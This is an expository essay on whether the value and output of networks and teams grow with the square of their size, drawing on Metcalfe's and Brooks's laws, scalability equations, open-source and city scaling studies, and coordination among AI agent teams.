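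Tilly drew another prediction from Metcalfe's law in the forum thread *One counter-example, and a possible new POV* (2005). If the law were true, a company could dominate a market, raise its prices substantially and rely on network effects to keep competitors out. He thought this worked less well in practice than the law would predict. Another member, drewk, objected that a smaller network might be more valuable if it had the most popular members. Tilly replied that this was possible but highly unlikely, and asked for examples. The exchange shows a limit of all these formulas, which use the number of members and ignore who they are.

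The software entrepreneur Brad Templeton reviewed a draft of the 2006 article for its publisher. In *The Opposite of Metcalfe's Law*, he noted that separate email systems had joined into one network, while instant messaging services had mostly stayed apart. Both connect people in pairs, so the number of possible connections cannot explain the difference. He also doubted that investors had ever relied on the square of the number of members. During the dot-com boom they valued companies in proportion to "eyeballs" and page views, and the draft gave no example of a site with 10,000 members selling for four times the price of one with 5,000.

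### When the square can hold

The essayist Gwern Branwen considers Odlyzko and Tilly's arguments "quite poor", both theoretically flawed and contradicted by data from companies such as Facebook and Tencent. The n log n derivation does miss something important about how networks grow, because it assumes that a member's best partner is worth the same whether the network has ten members or ten million. But when only ten people in a country have telephones, a subscriber's best friend is probably not among them.

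In a comment on Templeton's blog post *On the refutation of Metcalfe's law* (2006), rjh attributed an older derivation of the square to a Professor Staelin at MIT, who used it in the business case for a satellite network. Suppose that n of M potential subscriber organisations have joined. If a subscriber is equally likely to want to reach any of the M, the chance that the other party is on the network is n/M. Adding this up over n subscribers gives n²/M, which grows as the square of n.

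The result does not require people to have many contacts, or equally valuable ones. Suppose a million people have ten friends each and join a network at random. When 10,000 have joined, each member finds 0.1 friends there on average, and the network has 500 used connections. When 100,000 have joined, each member finds one friend on average, and the network has 50,000 used connections. Membership has grown tenfold and used connections a hundredfold, although nobody wants more than ten contacts. In the three-factor formula, u stays constant because new members include friends whom existing members already wanted to reach.

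According to rjh, critics soon pointed out that people don't join at random. Relationships form clusters, and people tend to subscribe when those they know subscribe. If ten friends always join together, each has all their contacts from the first day, and used connections grow only in proportion to the number of members. While they are spreading, real networks probably fall between random joining and joining in whole groups.

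Random joining also makes value grow with the square of the network's size only until everyone has joined. After that, the network can grow only if the population does, and newcomers no longer complete anyone's existing circle. An operator who expands from a thousand AI agents to a million usually creates the additional agents. The first thousand were not waiting to reach particular agents among the other 999,000, so the best theoretical case for the square does not apply to such a network.

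### Networks that lose value as they grow

All the rules so far assume that adding a member does no harm. Templeton thought the possibility of harm was the main omission in the 2006 article. In a mailing list or newsgroup, every new member can send messages to all the others. Spam and quarrels increase, but worthwhile messages can also become too numerous. He argued that nobody can handle 500 well-reasoned opinions on one topic. Past some size, dealing with the messages takes readers more effort than the messages are worth.

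Templeton also considered communities where people ask questions. If all n members read a typical question and 1% of them can answer it, the chance that at least one can help is 1 − 0.99^n. This is about 10% with 10 members, 63% with 100 and 99.3% with 500. While the community is small, this chance and the number of people asking both grow nearly in proportion to n, so total value grows almost as the square of n. By 500 members nearly every question gets an answer, and further growth only brings in more people to ask. Templeton thought the value of large communities would at best grow in proportion to their size, and he expected many to do worse as uninteresting questions drive away the people who can answer them.

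Moderators, search and recommendation systems can keep a large network useful by showing each member less of it. In the discussion under his post, Templeton compared the result to the letters page of a magazine, where somebody chooses a few contributions for everyone to read. Such a network can still gain value as it grows, because the selection can improve. But most pairs of members no longer exchange anything, and the network's value depends on how well the selection works. Templeton accepted that excess messages are not a problem on every network, and he gave no measurements of where the decline begins on the networks that do have the problem.

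Templeton concluded that no single law covers all networks, and the arguments about attention, unequal partners and adoption support this conclusion. Growth as n log n is one of several possibilities, and it depends on a ranking of partners that its proponents assumed. Growth as n² depends on Reed's stronger premise that the value per possible connection is constant. Staelin's derivation justifies that premise for a network spreading at random through a fixed population, but forecasters who apply n² to AI agents have mostly taken it for granted.

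## The case that connections are mainly a cost

Five years before Metcalfe's slide, Fred Brooks treated the same number of pairs as a cost in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book on managing software projects that drew on his time in charge of IBM's OS/360 operating system. He argued that if workers must coordinate each part of a job separately with every other part, the communication effort grows as n(n−1)/2. Three workers need three times as much communication as two, and four need six times as much. In a later chapter, Brooks added that n workers form almost 2^n potential teams "within which coordination must occur", the same groups that Reed later counted as a source of value.

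### Brooks's law

Managers estimated jobs in man-months, one person's work for a month, as if twelve people could do in one month what one person does in twelve. Brooks accepted this for reaping wheat or picking cotton, where workers don't need to talk to one another. Other jobs cannot be divided at all. His example is pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are involved. Most software falls in between, because several people can share the work but have to talk to one another, and somebody has to train each newcomer.

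Brooks worked through the example of a 12 man-month job that three people should finish in four months. The first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one, leaving 9 man-months of work and two months to do it. The manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so only two people make progress, and 7 man-months of work remain for a team of five with one month left. The manager also has to divide the work again, which wastes some of the finished work, and testing takes longer. Brooks concluded that the project would be just as late as if nobody had joined. "Oversimplifying outrageously", he stated his law: adding manpower to a late software project makes it later.

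Brooks's figures support a weaker conclusion. Five people need 1.4 months for 7 man-months of work, so they would finish after 4.4 months, while the original three would have finished after 5. The newcomers delay the project only if redividing the work and testing for longer add more than 3 man-months. Brooks wrote only that "substantially more" than 7 would remain. Newcomers also need training only once, so the law fits a project near its deadline better than one with years to run. O'Reilly's *Notes and References* to the book include an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can add about 30% to its staff each year. At that rate, doubling the staff takes a little over two and a half years.

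Brooks also reported productivity data from Joel Aron, a manager at IBM, who compared nine large systems. Programmers wrote about 10,000 instructions a year on systems with very few interactions among people and parts, 5,000 with some interactions and 1,500 with many. Interaction appears to reduce output here, but systems with many interacting parts are also harder to write. Brooks cited another study in which effort grew as the 1.5 power of a program's length, and he suspected that something similar holds for a programmer working alone. So part of the lost output probably comes from the program's complexity, however many people write it.

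Brooks's remedy was to reduce the number of people who have to agree. Harlan Mills had proposed organising programmers like a surgical team. One "surgeon" designs, writes and tests the program, a copilot discusses the design and can step in, and eight others handle work such as records, tools and test cases. A project with 200 people then has only 20 surgeons to coordinate, who form 190 pairs, compared with 19,900 among the whole staff. Brooks could cite only one small trial of the idea, though it had gone extremely well.

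### Work that has to happen in order

Some work would still have to happen in sequence even if communication were free. Amdahl's law describes the resulting limit. It takes its name from a 1967 paper by the computer designer Gene Amdahl, although the paper did not contain the equation, as *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) points out. If a fraction s of a job has to happen one step at a time, and N workers share the rest equally, they finish faster than one worker by a factor of

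speed-up = 1/(s + (1−s)/N)

If 5% of a task must be done sequentially (s = 5%), ten workers are 6.9 times as fast as one, a hundred are 16.8 times as fast, and a thousand are 19.6 times as fast. No number of workers can reach 20 times, because the sequential part alone takes a twentieth of the original time. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies this limit to teams of AI agents. If only half of a task can run in parallel, a team of any size can at most double the speed.

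Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more computers usually take on larger jobs. Suppose a translation project needs 5 days of planning and 95 days of translating. After the same 5 days of planning, a hundred translators working for 95 days produce a hundred times as much text. Counting the planning, that is about 95 times the original work in 100 days. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies both ideas to AI agents, treating human judgement on new steps as the sequential part. In this model, adding agents does little to speed up a novel task but lets people complete many more routine ones.

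### When another worker reduces output

In both of these formulas, an additional worker never makes things worse. In 1993 Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, published an equation in which one can. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, compares its final term to Brooks's law, with people in place of processors. The equation, known as the universal scalability law, gives the output of N workers as a multiple of one worker's output:

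C(N) = N/(1 + α(N−1) + βN(N−1))

*A Methodology for Optimizing Multithreaded System Scalability on Multi-cores* (Gunther, Subramanyam and Parvu, 2011) explains α as the delay from waiting for a shared resource, such as a file that only one worker can edit at a time. β represents the time pairs of workers spend exchanging data to keep their copies of the same information consistent. When β is zero, the equation reduces to Amdahl's law with s = α. The size of each delay depends on the task. *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (Holtman and Gunther, 2008) lists text searches and read-only database queries as work with neither delay. Online reservations have both because many users change the same records.

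Suppose a job would take one worker 1,000 days, with illustrative values of α = 0.05 and β = 0.001. Fifty days of the work must be done one step at a time, the other 950 can be split evenly among the workers, and each worker spends one day reconciling results with each colleague.

| Workers | Divided work (days) | Sequential work and queueing (days) | Reconciling (days) | Total (days) | Output relative to one worker |
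|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 50 | 0 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 95 | 50 | 9 | 154 | 6.5 |
| 31 | 30.6 | 50 | 30 | 110.6 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 50 | 99 | 158.5 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50 | 999 | 1,050 | 0.95 |

A hundred workers produce slightly less than ten, and a thousand produce less than one. To find the best size, write the time that N workers need as a share of one worker's time:

(1−α)/N + α + β(N−1)

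Near size N, another worker saves about (1−α)/N² by sharing the divided work and adds β in reconciling. Output peaks where the saving equals the added cost, which gives

N* = √((1−α)/β)

In the example, the best team size is √950, or about 31 workers. Because of the square root, doubling that size requires cutting β to a quarter of its value.

Gunther and his co-authors fitted the law to memcached, a program that many websites use to keep data in memory. Its output peaked between six and seven threads, the strands of work that run in parallel. All threads had to wait for a single lock on the stored data. Engineers split the data into partitions, each with its own lock, and gave each thread its own statistics to update. In a separate before-and-after comparison, these changes raised the estimated peak from 22 threads to 48. Engineers can therefore change the best size by rearranging the work.

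A peak is also hard to predict from small groups. Measurements of a Java business application with up to 800 users suggested that its output would peak at about 12,200 users. When Gunther and colleagues added measurements at heavier loads, the estimate fell to about 2,000. Fitting this curve to teams of five or ten AI agents and extending it to thousands risks an error at least as large, in either direction.

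The law leaves out every benefit of working together, because C(N) cannot exceed N as long as α and β are not negative. When five users of a web application appeared to get 5.67 times the output of one, Gunther and his co-authors treated the result as a mistake, and engineers traced it to the testing software. That was sensible for a web server, but two specialists with different skills may finish a job that neither could do alone, and the equation rules this out. Neither the equation nor Qian and Liu's squared multiplier can settle whether connections help on balance.

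### How structure reduces the number of links

Coordination work grows with the square of the group's size only if every pair has to coordinate. In a star, where everyone deals with one coordinator, n members have n−1 links. A hierarchy in which everyone except the person at the top has one manager also has n−1. If each manager has ten direct reports, 1,000 workers need 111 managers, and the 1,111 members have 1,110 links out of 616,605 possible connections.

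A star and a hierarchy with the same number of links can work very differently. In a star of 1,000 workers, a coordinator who spends a minute on each report needs almost 17 hours to read them all. In the hierarchy, each manager reads ten, so a summary can pass through all three levels in half an hour. The drawbacks are that about a tenth of the members are managers and that each summary leaves something out. Brooks called the tree structure a "barely passable approximation" to how people in an organisation need to communicate, which is why companies add committees and task forces.

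Dividing a product into modules reduces the need to communicate. Workers on one module need to know what another module does, but not how it does it. OS/360's managers initially did the opposite and gave every programmer a copy of all the project's documents. Within six months each copy was about five feet thick, and about 150 changed pages arrived each day. The computer scientist David Parnas proposed shielding programmers from the details of parts they were not building. Brooks thought this was sound design but warned against depending on it, because it works only if the definitions of how modules fit together are complete and precise.

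Suppose that, in the 1,000-day example, good modules let each worker reconcile results with only ten colleagues. Reconciling then takes ten days in any larger team, and 1,000 workers finish in about 61 days instead of 1,050, so their output is about 16 times one worker's. Output no longer peaks and then falls as the team grows, but it still levels off at just under 17 times one worker's because of the sequential work and the ten days of reconciling.

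Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested a version of the surgical team on AI agents in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*. They describe the quadratic count as an upper bound on interactions, since many pairs may never communicate. For the same reason, it is also an upper bound on the number of connections that bring benefits. A critic who rejects Metcalfe's law because members use few of their possible connections cannot then count the work of coordinating all of them against the network.

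### Why AI agents might escape these costs

Many of the problems Brooks described come from human limits. Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, argues that AI workers would not have these limits. He imagines a company staffed entirely by future AI systems that can do almost anything a person can. When it needs another engineer, it copies its best one, including the skills, judgement and unwritten knowledge that a human newcomer would take years to acquire. It can also copy a whole team that works well together and give each copy a different project. Vyssotsky's limit of 30% a year on staff growth would not apply to such a company.

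Copies would also need little persuading, whereas employees in a human company may pursue their own interests or misjudge what matters most to the firm. Patel suggests that copies of a single AI chief executive could replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and follow one plan. A central copy could learn from what all the others see, through summaries or direct changes to the numbers that store its knowledge. Models could also exchange their internal representations instead of words, so Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". With coordination this easy, he thinks firms could grow far larger than any today. He was 25% confident in the overall picture.

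Shared memory is already reducing some of the overhead. Many systems send every agent a copy of a shared document at every step, even if nothing has changed. With five agents, 50 steps and a document of 8,192 tokens, this takes about 2 million tokens. Parakhin (2026), in *Token Coherence*, argues that the waste comes from this design and is not inherent in coordination. His alternative, borrowed from computer processors, marks an agent's copy as out of date when the document changes, and the agent fetches a new copy only when it needs one. In simulations, this saved 95% of the tokens when edits were rare and 84% when they were frequent.

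The case for AI agents is strongest on training and conflicts of interest, because copying agents could nearly eliminate both. Fast reading is a weaker argument, because α and β are ratios. If an agent reads a hundred times faster than a person but also does its other work a hundred times faster, both ratios and the best team size stay the same. The team finishes sooner, but adding members beyond that size still reduces output. To support larger teams, communication has to speed up more than the work itself.

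### Costs that remain

Suppose it does, and β in the example falls to a hundredth of its value. The team size with the highest output grows from 31 workers to about 308, but that output rises only from 9.0 to 17.8 times one worker's. Even with perfect communication, it would stay below 20 times one worker's, because 5% of the work still has to be done one step after another. An automated firm would have to shorten those steps too. Copies could make many decisions in parallel that one executive now makes in turn, but an experiment has to finish before anyone can use its result to plan the next one.

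Patel's central copy would also have a finite context window. If 30,000 AI managers each produced a million tokens of notes a day, the central copy would have to rely on summaries or find a way to learn from the 30 billion tokens without reading them all in one context. Patel notes that a narrow channel can be useful because it forces the sender to compress information into an insight. Copies with the same aims can also have different information, so two identical agents that have read different parts of a project can each make sensible decisions that are incompatible.

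This becomes a practical problem when agents edit the same work. In the experiments by Mieczkowski and colleagues, agents that chose their own tasks overwrote one another's files. Engineers at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, prevented such clashes with locks, but twenty agents then slowed to the output of two or three, according to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. If waiting for locks explains the whole loss, α was between 0.30 and 0.47.

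Cursor then had some agents plan and others carry out tasks without talking to one another. Hundreds could now work on the same code with few conflicts. This resembles Brooks's division between those who design and those who build, though Lin found that not every idea from human organisations carried over. An agent assigned to combine the others' work caused more bottlenecks than it removed. Planners in a later and much faster swarm still ran into conflicts that Cursor called "split-brain design", according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

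Somebody also has to check the agents' work. As a rule of thumb, Brooks allotted a third of a software schedule to planning, a sixth to coding and half to testing. If agents wrote the code instantly and changed nothing else, the project would finish only a sixth sooner. In one of Cursor's experiments, agents added about 266,000 lines to an existing program and removed 193,000 in a little over three weeks, and Lin wrote that the result still needed careful review. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 530 hours to read the additions. Other agents can share the reviewing, but copies of the same model may overlook the same mistakes.

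## The case that organisation makes groups more capable, and what human groups show

Human institutions catch mistakes partly by giving people different jobs. An auditor checks accounts someone else kept, and a defence lawyer looks for holes in the prosecution's case. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, March 2026) that AI's next large gains will come from arrangements like these rather than from a single machine that improves itself until it surpasses everybody.

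### Intelligence from institutions

In their account, every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social unit, while individual brains stayed much the same. Language let each generation build on what the last had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then allowed institutions to do things that none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe could run a grain accounting system without knowing what it did for the economy.

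Evans and colleagues want AI developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A courtroom works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. They think large groups of agents will need similar roles. For example, a government's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm. An agent with a hard problem could also make copies of itself, have them argue or work on separate parts, and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could do the same.

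None of this requires value to grow as the square of the number of agents. Suppose a group's output is K × n^b, where n is its size and K depends on how the group works. If a team of ten introduces independent review and delivers twice as much working software as a result, it has doubled K, but it still has 45 possible connections. Good institutions might also raise b by letting a group grow with less coordination. But Evans and colleagues estimate neither K nor b, so even a forecaster who accepts their whole argument can't get a growth rate from it.

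Their best evidence about AI comes from inside single models. In earlier work they found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out something like a debate between different points of view before answering. By prompting for these debates and amplifying them, they showed that they help the models on hard problems. This supports their case for structured disagreement, but it is weak evidence about the value of adding agents, because one model wrote both sides of the debate.

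The historical evidence is harder to interpret. Evans and colleagues cite Robin Dunbar's work for the claim that primate intelligence grew with social group size. Dunbar's evidence was that primates in larger groups have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. That is an improvement in individual brains, and their account says such improvements did not cause the leaps in intelligence. Writing and bureaucracy fit their argument better, though populations, farming and trade were growing at the same time.

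### Collective stupidity

The network scientist Petter Holme replied the same month in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a post he called "friendly chatter". He admires Evans's work but found the argument hollow. Groups can solve problems that no member could solve alone, but they can also make their members stupider. Holme suggested that these two effects might now cancel out. In that case, collective intelligence would have produced the knowledge that AI learned from, but neither people nor agents would get much further. He said that nobody yet knows which story is true.

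Holme's evidence that collective intelligence doesn't scale is the diminishing return on investment in academic science. But total output can still grow when returns diminish. If discoveries grew as the square root of the number of scientists, quadrupling the scientists would halve the discoveries per scientist but double the total. Returns could also fall because the remaining problems are harder, even if scientists work together as well as ever.

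Organisation can still matter despite this objection, and collective stupidity is arguably an example of how it matters. A committee whose members all defer to the first speaker may make a worse decision than any of them would alone, and a secret ballot may fix the problem. But the objection does mean that we can't presume more interaction helps.

Holme also thinks people should stop arguing from analogies with human society, and admits he had just done so himself. Developers may optimise AI agents in ways that make them less and less like people. Human growth rates are therefore poor predictions for AI, but they are still a fair test of Metcalfe's law, which was originally about networks that people use.

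### Pulling on a rope

The oldest measurements come from the French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann, who published them in 1913. He found that when people pulled on a rope together, each person contributed less as the group grew. In the figures that textbooks usually reproduce, eight people pulled with about half the sum of their individual forces, or about four times the force of one person. That gives a scaling exponent of log 4 divided by log 8, or about 0.67.

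Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2015), in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, note that Ringelmann mainly blamed coordination, which gets harder as more people pull together, but also thought motivation might matter. In 1974 the psychologist Alan Ingham and colleagues separated the two explanations by blindfolding volunteers and putting them at the front of the rope, with assistants behind them who only pretended to pull. The volunteers still pulled less hard than they did alone, even though they had nobody to coordinate with.

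Psychologists call this social loafing and generally attribute it to a lack of individual accountability. Restoring lost effort therefore requires measuring each person's pull, whereas someone calling out a rhythm can restore lost coordination. If AI agents don't hold back when others are working, the part of the human loss caused by loafing will not carry over to them.

### Two studies of open-source software

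Writing software leaves much more room for specialists and new ideas than pulling a rope does. Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve, record the date and author of each saved set of changes, called a commit. Researchers can therefore compare a project's output with the number of people working on it, but two groups who did so reached opposite conclusions.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, divided the histories of 164 software projects into five-day windows and counted the commits and active developers in each. Commits grew as a power of the number of developers, with an average exponent of about 4/3, so doubling the number of active developers multiplied output by about 2.5. For the Apache web server, the exponent was about 1.5.

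Scholtes and colleagues studied 58 popular projects with at least 50 developers each and more than 580,000 commits in total. They measured output week by week, but counted everyone who had committed in the previous 295 days as part of the team. The exponent was 0.25 for commits and 0.14 for characters changed, so doubling a team adds only 19% to its total commits and 10% to the total characters changed.

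The choice of time window can produce this kind of disagreement within a single project. Suppose a project has 20 regular developers. In a quiet week, five of them make two commits each, for a total of 10. In the week before a release, 15 of them make four each, for a total of 60. The number of active developers has tripled and output has risen sixfold, which gives an exponent of 1.63. But the deadline may have caused both increases, without any developer making another more productive. By the 295-day count, the team had 20 members in both weeks. If another 20 people each fixed one small bug and left, the count would stay at 40 for most of a year while weekly output hardly changed, so the exponent would be close to zero. However, when Scholtes and colleagues repeated their analysis without people who had committed only once, output per developer still fell as teams grew.

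The two groups also disagreed about how to measure output. Scholtes and colleagues objected to counting commits because people in large teams tend to save their work in smaller pieces to avoid conflicts. They added that n active developers must make at least n commits, so the total has to grow at least in proportion to n. Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, answered the second point with a counterexample in which five developers make 32 commits and 25 developers make 86. Everyone has made at least one commit, yet the team five times as large has made only 2.7 times as many. They also pointed out that a one-character change can close a serious security hole.

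The choice of output measure probably explains little of the disagreement, though. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) compared eight measures, including commits, characters changed and code complexity, and found that average output per developer was highly correlated across all of them.

A third explanation was that the two groups had studied different kinds of project. Of the 164 projects in the 2014 study, 134 had fewer than 50 contributors, and the gains faded above 30 or 40. Maillart and Sornette concluded that both results could be right, theirs for projects with up to 30 to 50 people working at once and the other for larger ones.

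Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested whether the choice of projects mainly explained the conflicting results by applying each method to the other group's projects. If it did, the results should have largely swapped, but they didn't. The method of Sornette and colleagues gave exponents above 1 for 55 of the 58 large projects, and the method of Scholtes and colleagues gave exponents below 1 for 130 of the 159 mostly small projects that Gut and Goldman could trace.

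Gut and Goldman found a bias in each method. Sornette and colleagues had apparently averaged only periods in which the exponent differed from zero at a strict significance level, which tended to discard low exponents. The second method was sensitive to the start of a project, because founders often write a lot of code in private and upload it all at once when the project opens, which makes a tiny team look very productive. After Gut and Goldman removed the filter from the first method and the first 330 days of data from the second, about 85% of projects across both sets still had exponents above 1 by the first method, compared with 37% by the second. The different ways of counting a team may explain much of the remaining gap, but Gut and Goldman did not test this.

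An exponent above 1 can arise even if developers never communicate, provided their individual output varies widely enough. Sornette and colleagues point out that a few developers make most of the commits, and a larger group is more likely to include one of these exceptional people, so total output can grow faster than the number of developers. In their formula, the share of developers with more than r commits falls as 1/r^μ, and the exponent for total output is 1/μ when μ is below 1. For Apache, μ was about 0.92, which predicts an exponent of 1.09. The measured exponent was 1.5, so exceptional people do not seem to be the whole explanation there.

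Sornette and colleagues also propose that commits trigger further commits, as when one developer fixes a bug that another's change introduced. This would be a real effect of interaction, but developers also fix their own bugs, and Sornette and colleagues acknowledge that their simple model does not separate the two cases.

Gote and colleagues used the most balanced sample, choosing 201 projects from ten bands of team size, from two people to 1,711, so that small projects would not dominate. Teams twice as large produced 22% to 30% less per member, which means total output grew as team size raised to a power between about 0.49 and 0.64. These figures compare teams whose members edit the code of the same number of colleagues and spend the same share of their edits on other people's code. Since the number of colleagues tends to rise as small teams grow, they do not capture the full effect of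 adding people.

### Why cities stop far short of the square

Cities give the best-known evidence that larger groups produce more per person. *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2010) reports that wages, patents and crime all grow roughly as a city's population raised to the power 1.15. For the economic output of American metropolitan areas in 2006, it estimates an exponent of 1.126. The paper describes the general pattern as a 15% gain per person with each doubling of population, but 2^0.15 is about 1.11, so the gain is about 11%. If output grew in proportion to the number of possible pairs of people, the gain would be 100%. Since crime grows at about the same rate as patents, some of what increases with human contact is harmful.

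*The Origins of Scaling in Cities* (Bettencourt, 2013) offers an explanation of why the gain is so small. Burgess (2018), restating the model in *On the scaling of functional spaces, from smart cities to cloud computing*, notes that it assumes Metcalfe's law to set the upper limit on a city's output. The model then divides the number of pairs by the space in which people can meet.

Suppose N people live in an area A. *Modeling cities* (2019) sets out the argument that each person's output is proportional to the number of people they meet, which is proportional to population density, N/A. If A stayed the same, doubling N would double everybody's contacts, and total output would grow as N². But cities spread out as they grow. Bettencourt assumes that output per person keeps pace with the cost of travelling across the city, which is proportional to √A. N/A then grows in proportion to √A, so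 A grows as N^(2/3) and output per person as N^(1/3). Total output therefore grows as N^(4/3), which *Computational Socioeconomics* (2019) gives as the result for the version of the model without infrastructure.

The full model adds streets and other infrastructure, because people move around and meet there. Neighbours live about √(A/N) apart, so a network that reaches all N people takes up space proportional to N × √(A/N) = √(A × N). Since A grows as N^(2/3), the network grows as N^(5/6). The number of people per unit of network space, and so the number of contacts per person, grows only as N^(1/6). Total output therefore grows as N^(7/6), an exponent of about 1.17.

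A city that grows from 100,000 people to 6.4 million, or 64 times as many, would change as follows:

| Quantity | Growth rule | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Possible connections | N² | about 4,096 times |
| Area | N^(2/3) | 16 times |
| Space taken up by infrastructure | N^(5/6) | 32 times |
| Contacts per person | N^(1/6) | 2 times |
| Total output | N^(7/6) | 128 times |

Each resident of the larger city could meet 64 times as many people but meets only twice as many. Telephone records suggest that the number of connections people use grows at about this rate. According to *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019), the total number of mobile phone contacts grows as a city's population raised to a power of about 1.1 to 1.2. Doubling the population therefore gives each person 7% to 15% more contacts.

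The model's agreement with American data is not conclusive, because other models can produce similar exponents. *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024) reports no consensus on why a city's area and infrastructure grow as they do. Estimates also differ between countries. *Computational Socioeconomics* gives an exponent of about 1.15 for the economic output of major Dutch cities, but only mild deviations from proportional growth in England and Wales. Goff (2026), in *Interaction Across Cities*, finds that most estimates are below Bettencourt's prediction and that some show no clear gain.

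Goff suggests that people in small cities may make up for the cities' size by dealing with people elsewhere, a kind of contact that Bettencourt's model leaves out. The companion review *Urban Scaling* (2026) reports that people in denser cities tend to make more mobile phone calls. This casts some doubt on Goff's suggestion, because calls seem to accompany local contact rather than replace it.

Predicting a city's growth by comparing different cities in the same year is also risky, and *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities* examines this problem. Talented people may move to big cities because wages are already high there, which would raise the measured exponent even if living in a city made nobody more productive. Bettencourt and colleagues found that American cities that were unusually rich or inventive for their size tended to stay that way for decades.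 In the formula K × n^b, these cities have a persistently high K, perhaps because of their industries and institutions.

Sornette and colleagues suggest how the software and city exponents might be related. They treat a city as a collection of firms, clubs and other groups that barely interact, where each group's output grows with its size to the power of 4/3. If the groups stay the same size as the city grows, the city's output grows only in proportion to its population, as with Metcalfe's separate interest groups. If a few giant groups contain most of the people, the whole city has an exponent of 4/3.

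Between these extremes, they calculate the city's exponent by dividing 4/3 by a number, z, which is higher when large groups are rarer. For that exponent to be 1.15, z must be about 1.16. They cite an estimate of about 1.25 for American firms, which would give the city an exponent of only 1.07. The calculation also assumes that groups of every size have an exponent of 4/3, but in their own data the gains fade in projects of more than 30 or 40 developers. They still show that a city can have an exponent above 1 even if most of its residents never interact.

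### How connected a group should be

Larger cities and projects differ from smaller ones in many ways besides the number of possible connections. A cleaner test keeps the number of members fixed and changes who can learn from whom, as David Lazer and Allan Friedman did in a 2007 computer simulation. Their simulated problem-solvers could copy better solutions from their neighbours or look for their own improvements. Well-connected groups improved faster at first, but poorly connected groups eventually found better solutions. Good ideas spread so quickly in the well-connected groups that everybody soon worked on the same one and stopped exploring alternatives.

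Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd found a similar benefit in an experiment with people, published in 2016. Groups of six combined ingredients to invent better remedies for an imaginary virus. To make the best remedies, players had to develop two separate lines of discovery and then combine them. Partly connected groups did better than groups in which everyone could see everyone else's results, because they kept more variety in their remedies.

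Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had found the opposite in 2012. They had groups of 16 people search a hidden landscape for the highest score, with each player seeing the results of three neighbours. Groups did better when information could reach everyone in fewer steps. Every group used 24 of its 120 possible connections, so the difference could only have come from how the connections were arranged.

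Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the conflict between these results. In the search for a high score, news of a good location immediately helps everybody. In the task with imaginary remedies, groups did better if they kept a second line of work going while the first looked better. In both experiments the groups being compared were the same size, so a count of possible connections would predict no difference between them.

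The software records also suggest that the kind of connection matters. Gote and colleagues found that developers were more productive on average in teams whose members edited the code of more colleagues, but less productive in teams where a larger share of edits changed other people's code. Neither finding proves cause and effect, since a busy developer will edit more colleagues' code anyway. The average number of colleagues whose code a developer edited rose with team size at first but was similar in all teams above about 50 people, so beyond that size the number of connections in use grows roughly in proportion to the number of developers.

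Scholtes and colleagues found that output per developer fell fastest in projects where the links between developers multiplied fastest. The steepest fall was in ZF2, a framework for building websites, where characters changed per team member scaled with team size with an exponent of −1.9. Total output therefore had an exponent of −0.9, so it fell by almost half when the team doubled. Bulk uploads at the start of the project may exaggerate this fall. Total output in Specs, the project at the other extreme, had an exponent of 0.88, so it grew almost in proportion to team size.

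Adams and colleagues found that coordination effort grew more slowly than the number of developers in medium-sized teams, then rose steeply beyond a critical size. Scholtes and colleagues, who describe the study, attribute the slower growth to modular teams. According to Gut and Goldman, Murić and colleagues found that teams on projects with fewer than 20 contributors were more productive when a few developers did most of the work and others helped occasionally. This arrangement is much like the surgical team that Brooks recommended.

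### Exponents on both sides of 1

The main estimates of how output grows with group size differ widely, even for the same kind of work:

| Group and measure | Exponent | Output per member when the group doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source teams over 295 days, characters changed | 0.14 | −45% |
| Open-source teams over 295 days, commits | 0.25 | −41% |
| Open-source teams compared at equal levels of collaboration | 0.49 to 0.64 | −30% to −22% |
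| People pulling a rope, force | 0.67 | −21% |
| Cities, wages and patents | about 1.15 | +11% |
| Developers active in the same five days, commits | about 1.33 | +26% |
| Pair count | 2 | +100% |

No average in the table is close to 2. Individual projects in the five-day study had exponents from 1 to 3, so a few matched or exceeded the square over short periods. But these were bursts of activity in which deadlines could raise both the number of active developers and the work each one did. The exponent also fell to about 1 or below when more than 30 to 50 people were active at once. The city estimates cover populations from tens of thousands to tens of millions. Neither exponent necessarily holds for a group that grows from ten members to a million.

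## Whether the revenues of Facebook and Tencent confirm the square

Studies of internet use and social network revenues have found exponents of 2 and above. These studies are the best evidence for Metcalfe's law, and they meet Metcalfe's 2006 challenge to fit the competing rules to real networks.

Madureira, den Hartog and colleagues (2013), in *Empirical validation of Metcalfe's law*, used data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. They had identified 13 ways in which people turn information into economic value, and used a quadratic formula to measure how well each one converts access to information into value. Leo Van Hove (2016), in *Testing Metcalfe's law*, re-examined their results and, unlike them, found that the square fits better than n log n. He also found that some existing tests did not properly identify the market or the kind of network effect involved, and that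 some mixed figures for individuals with totals.

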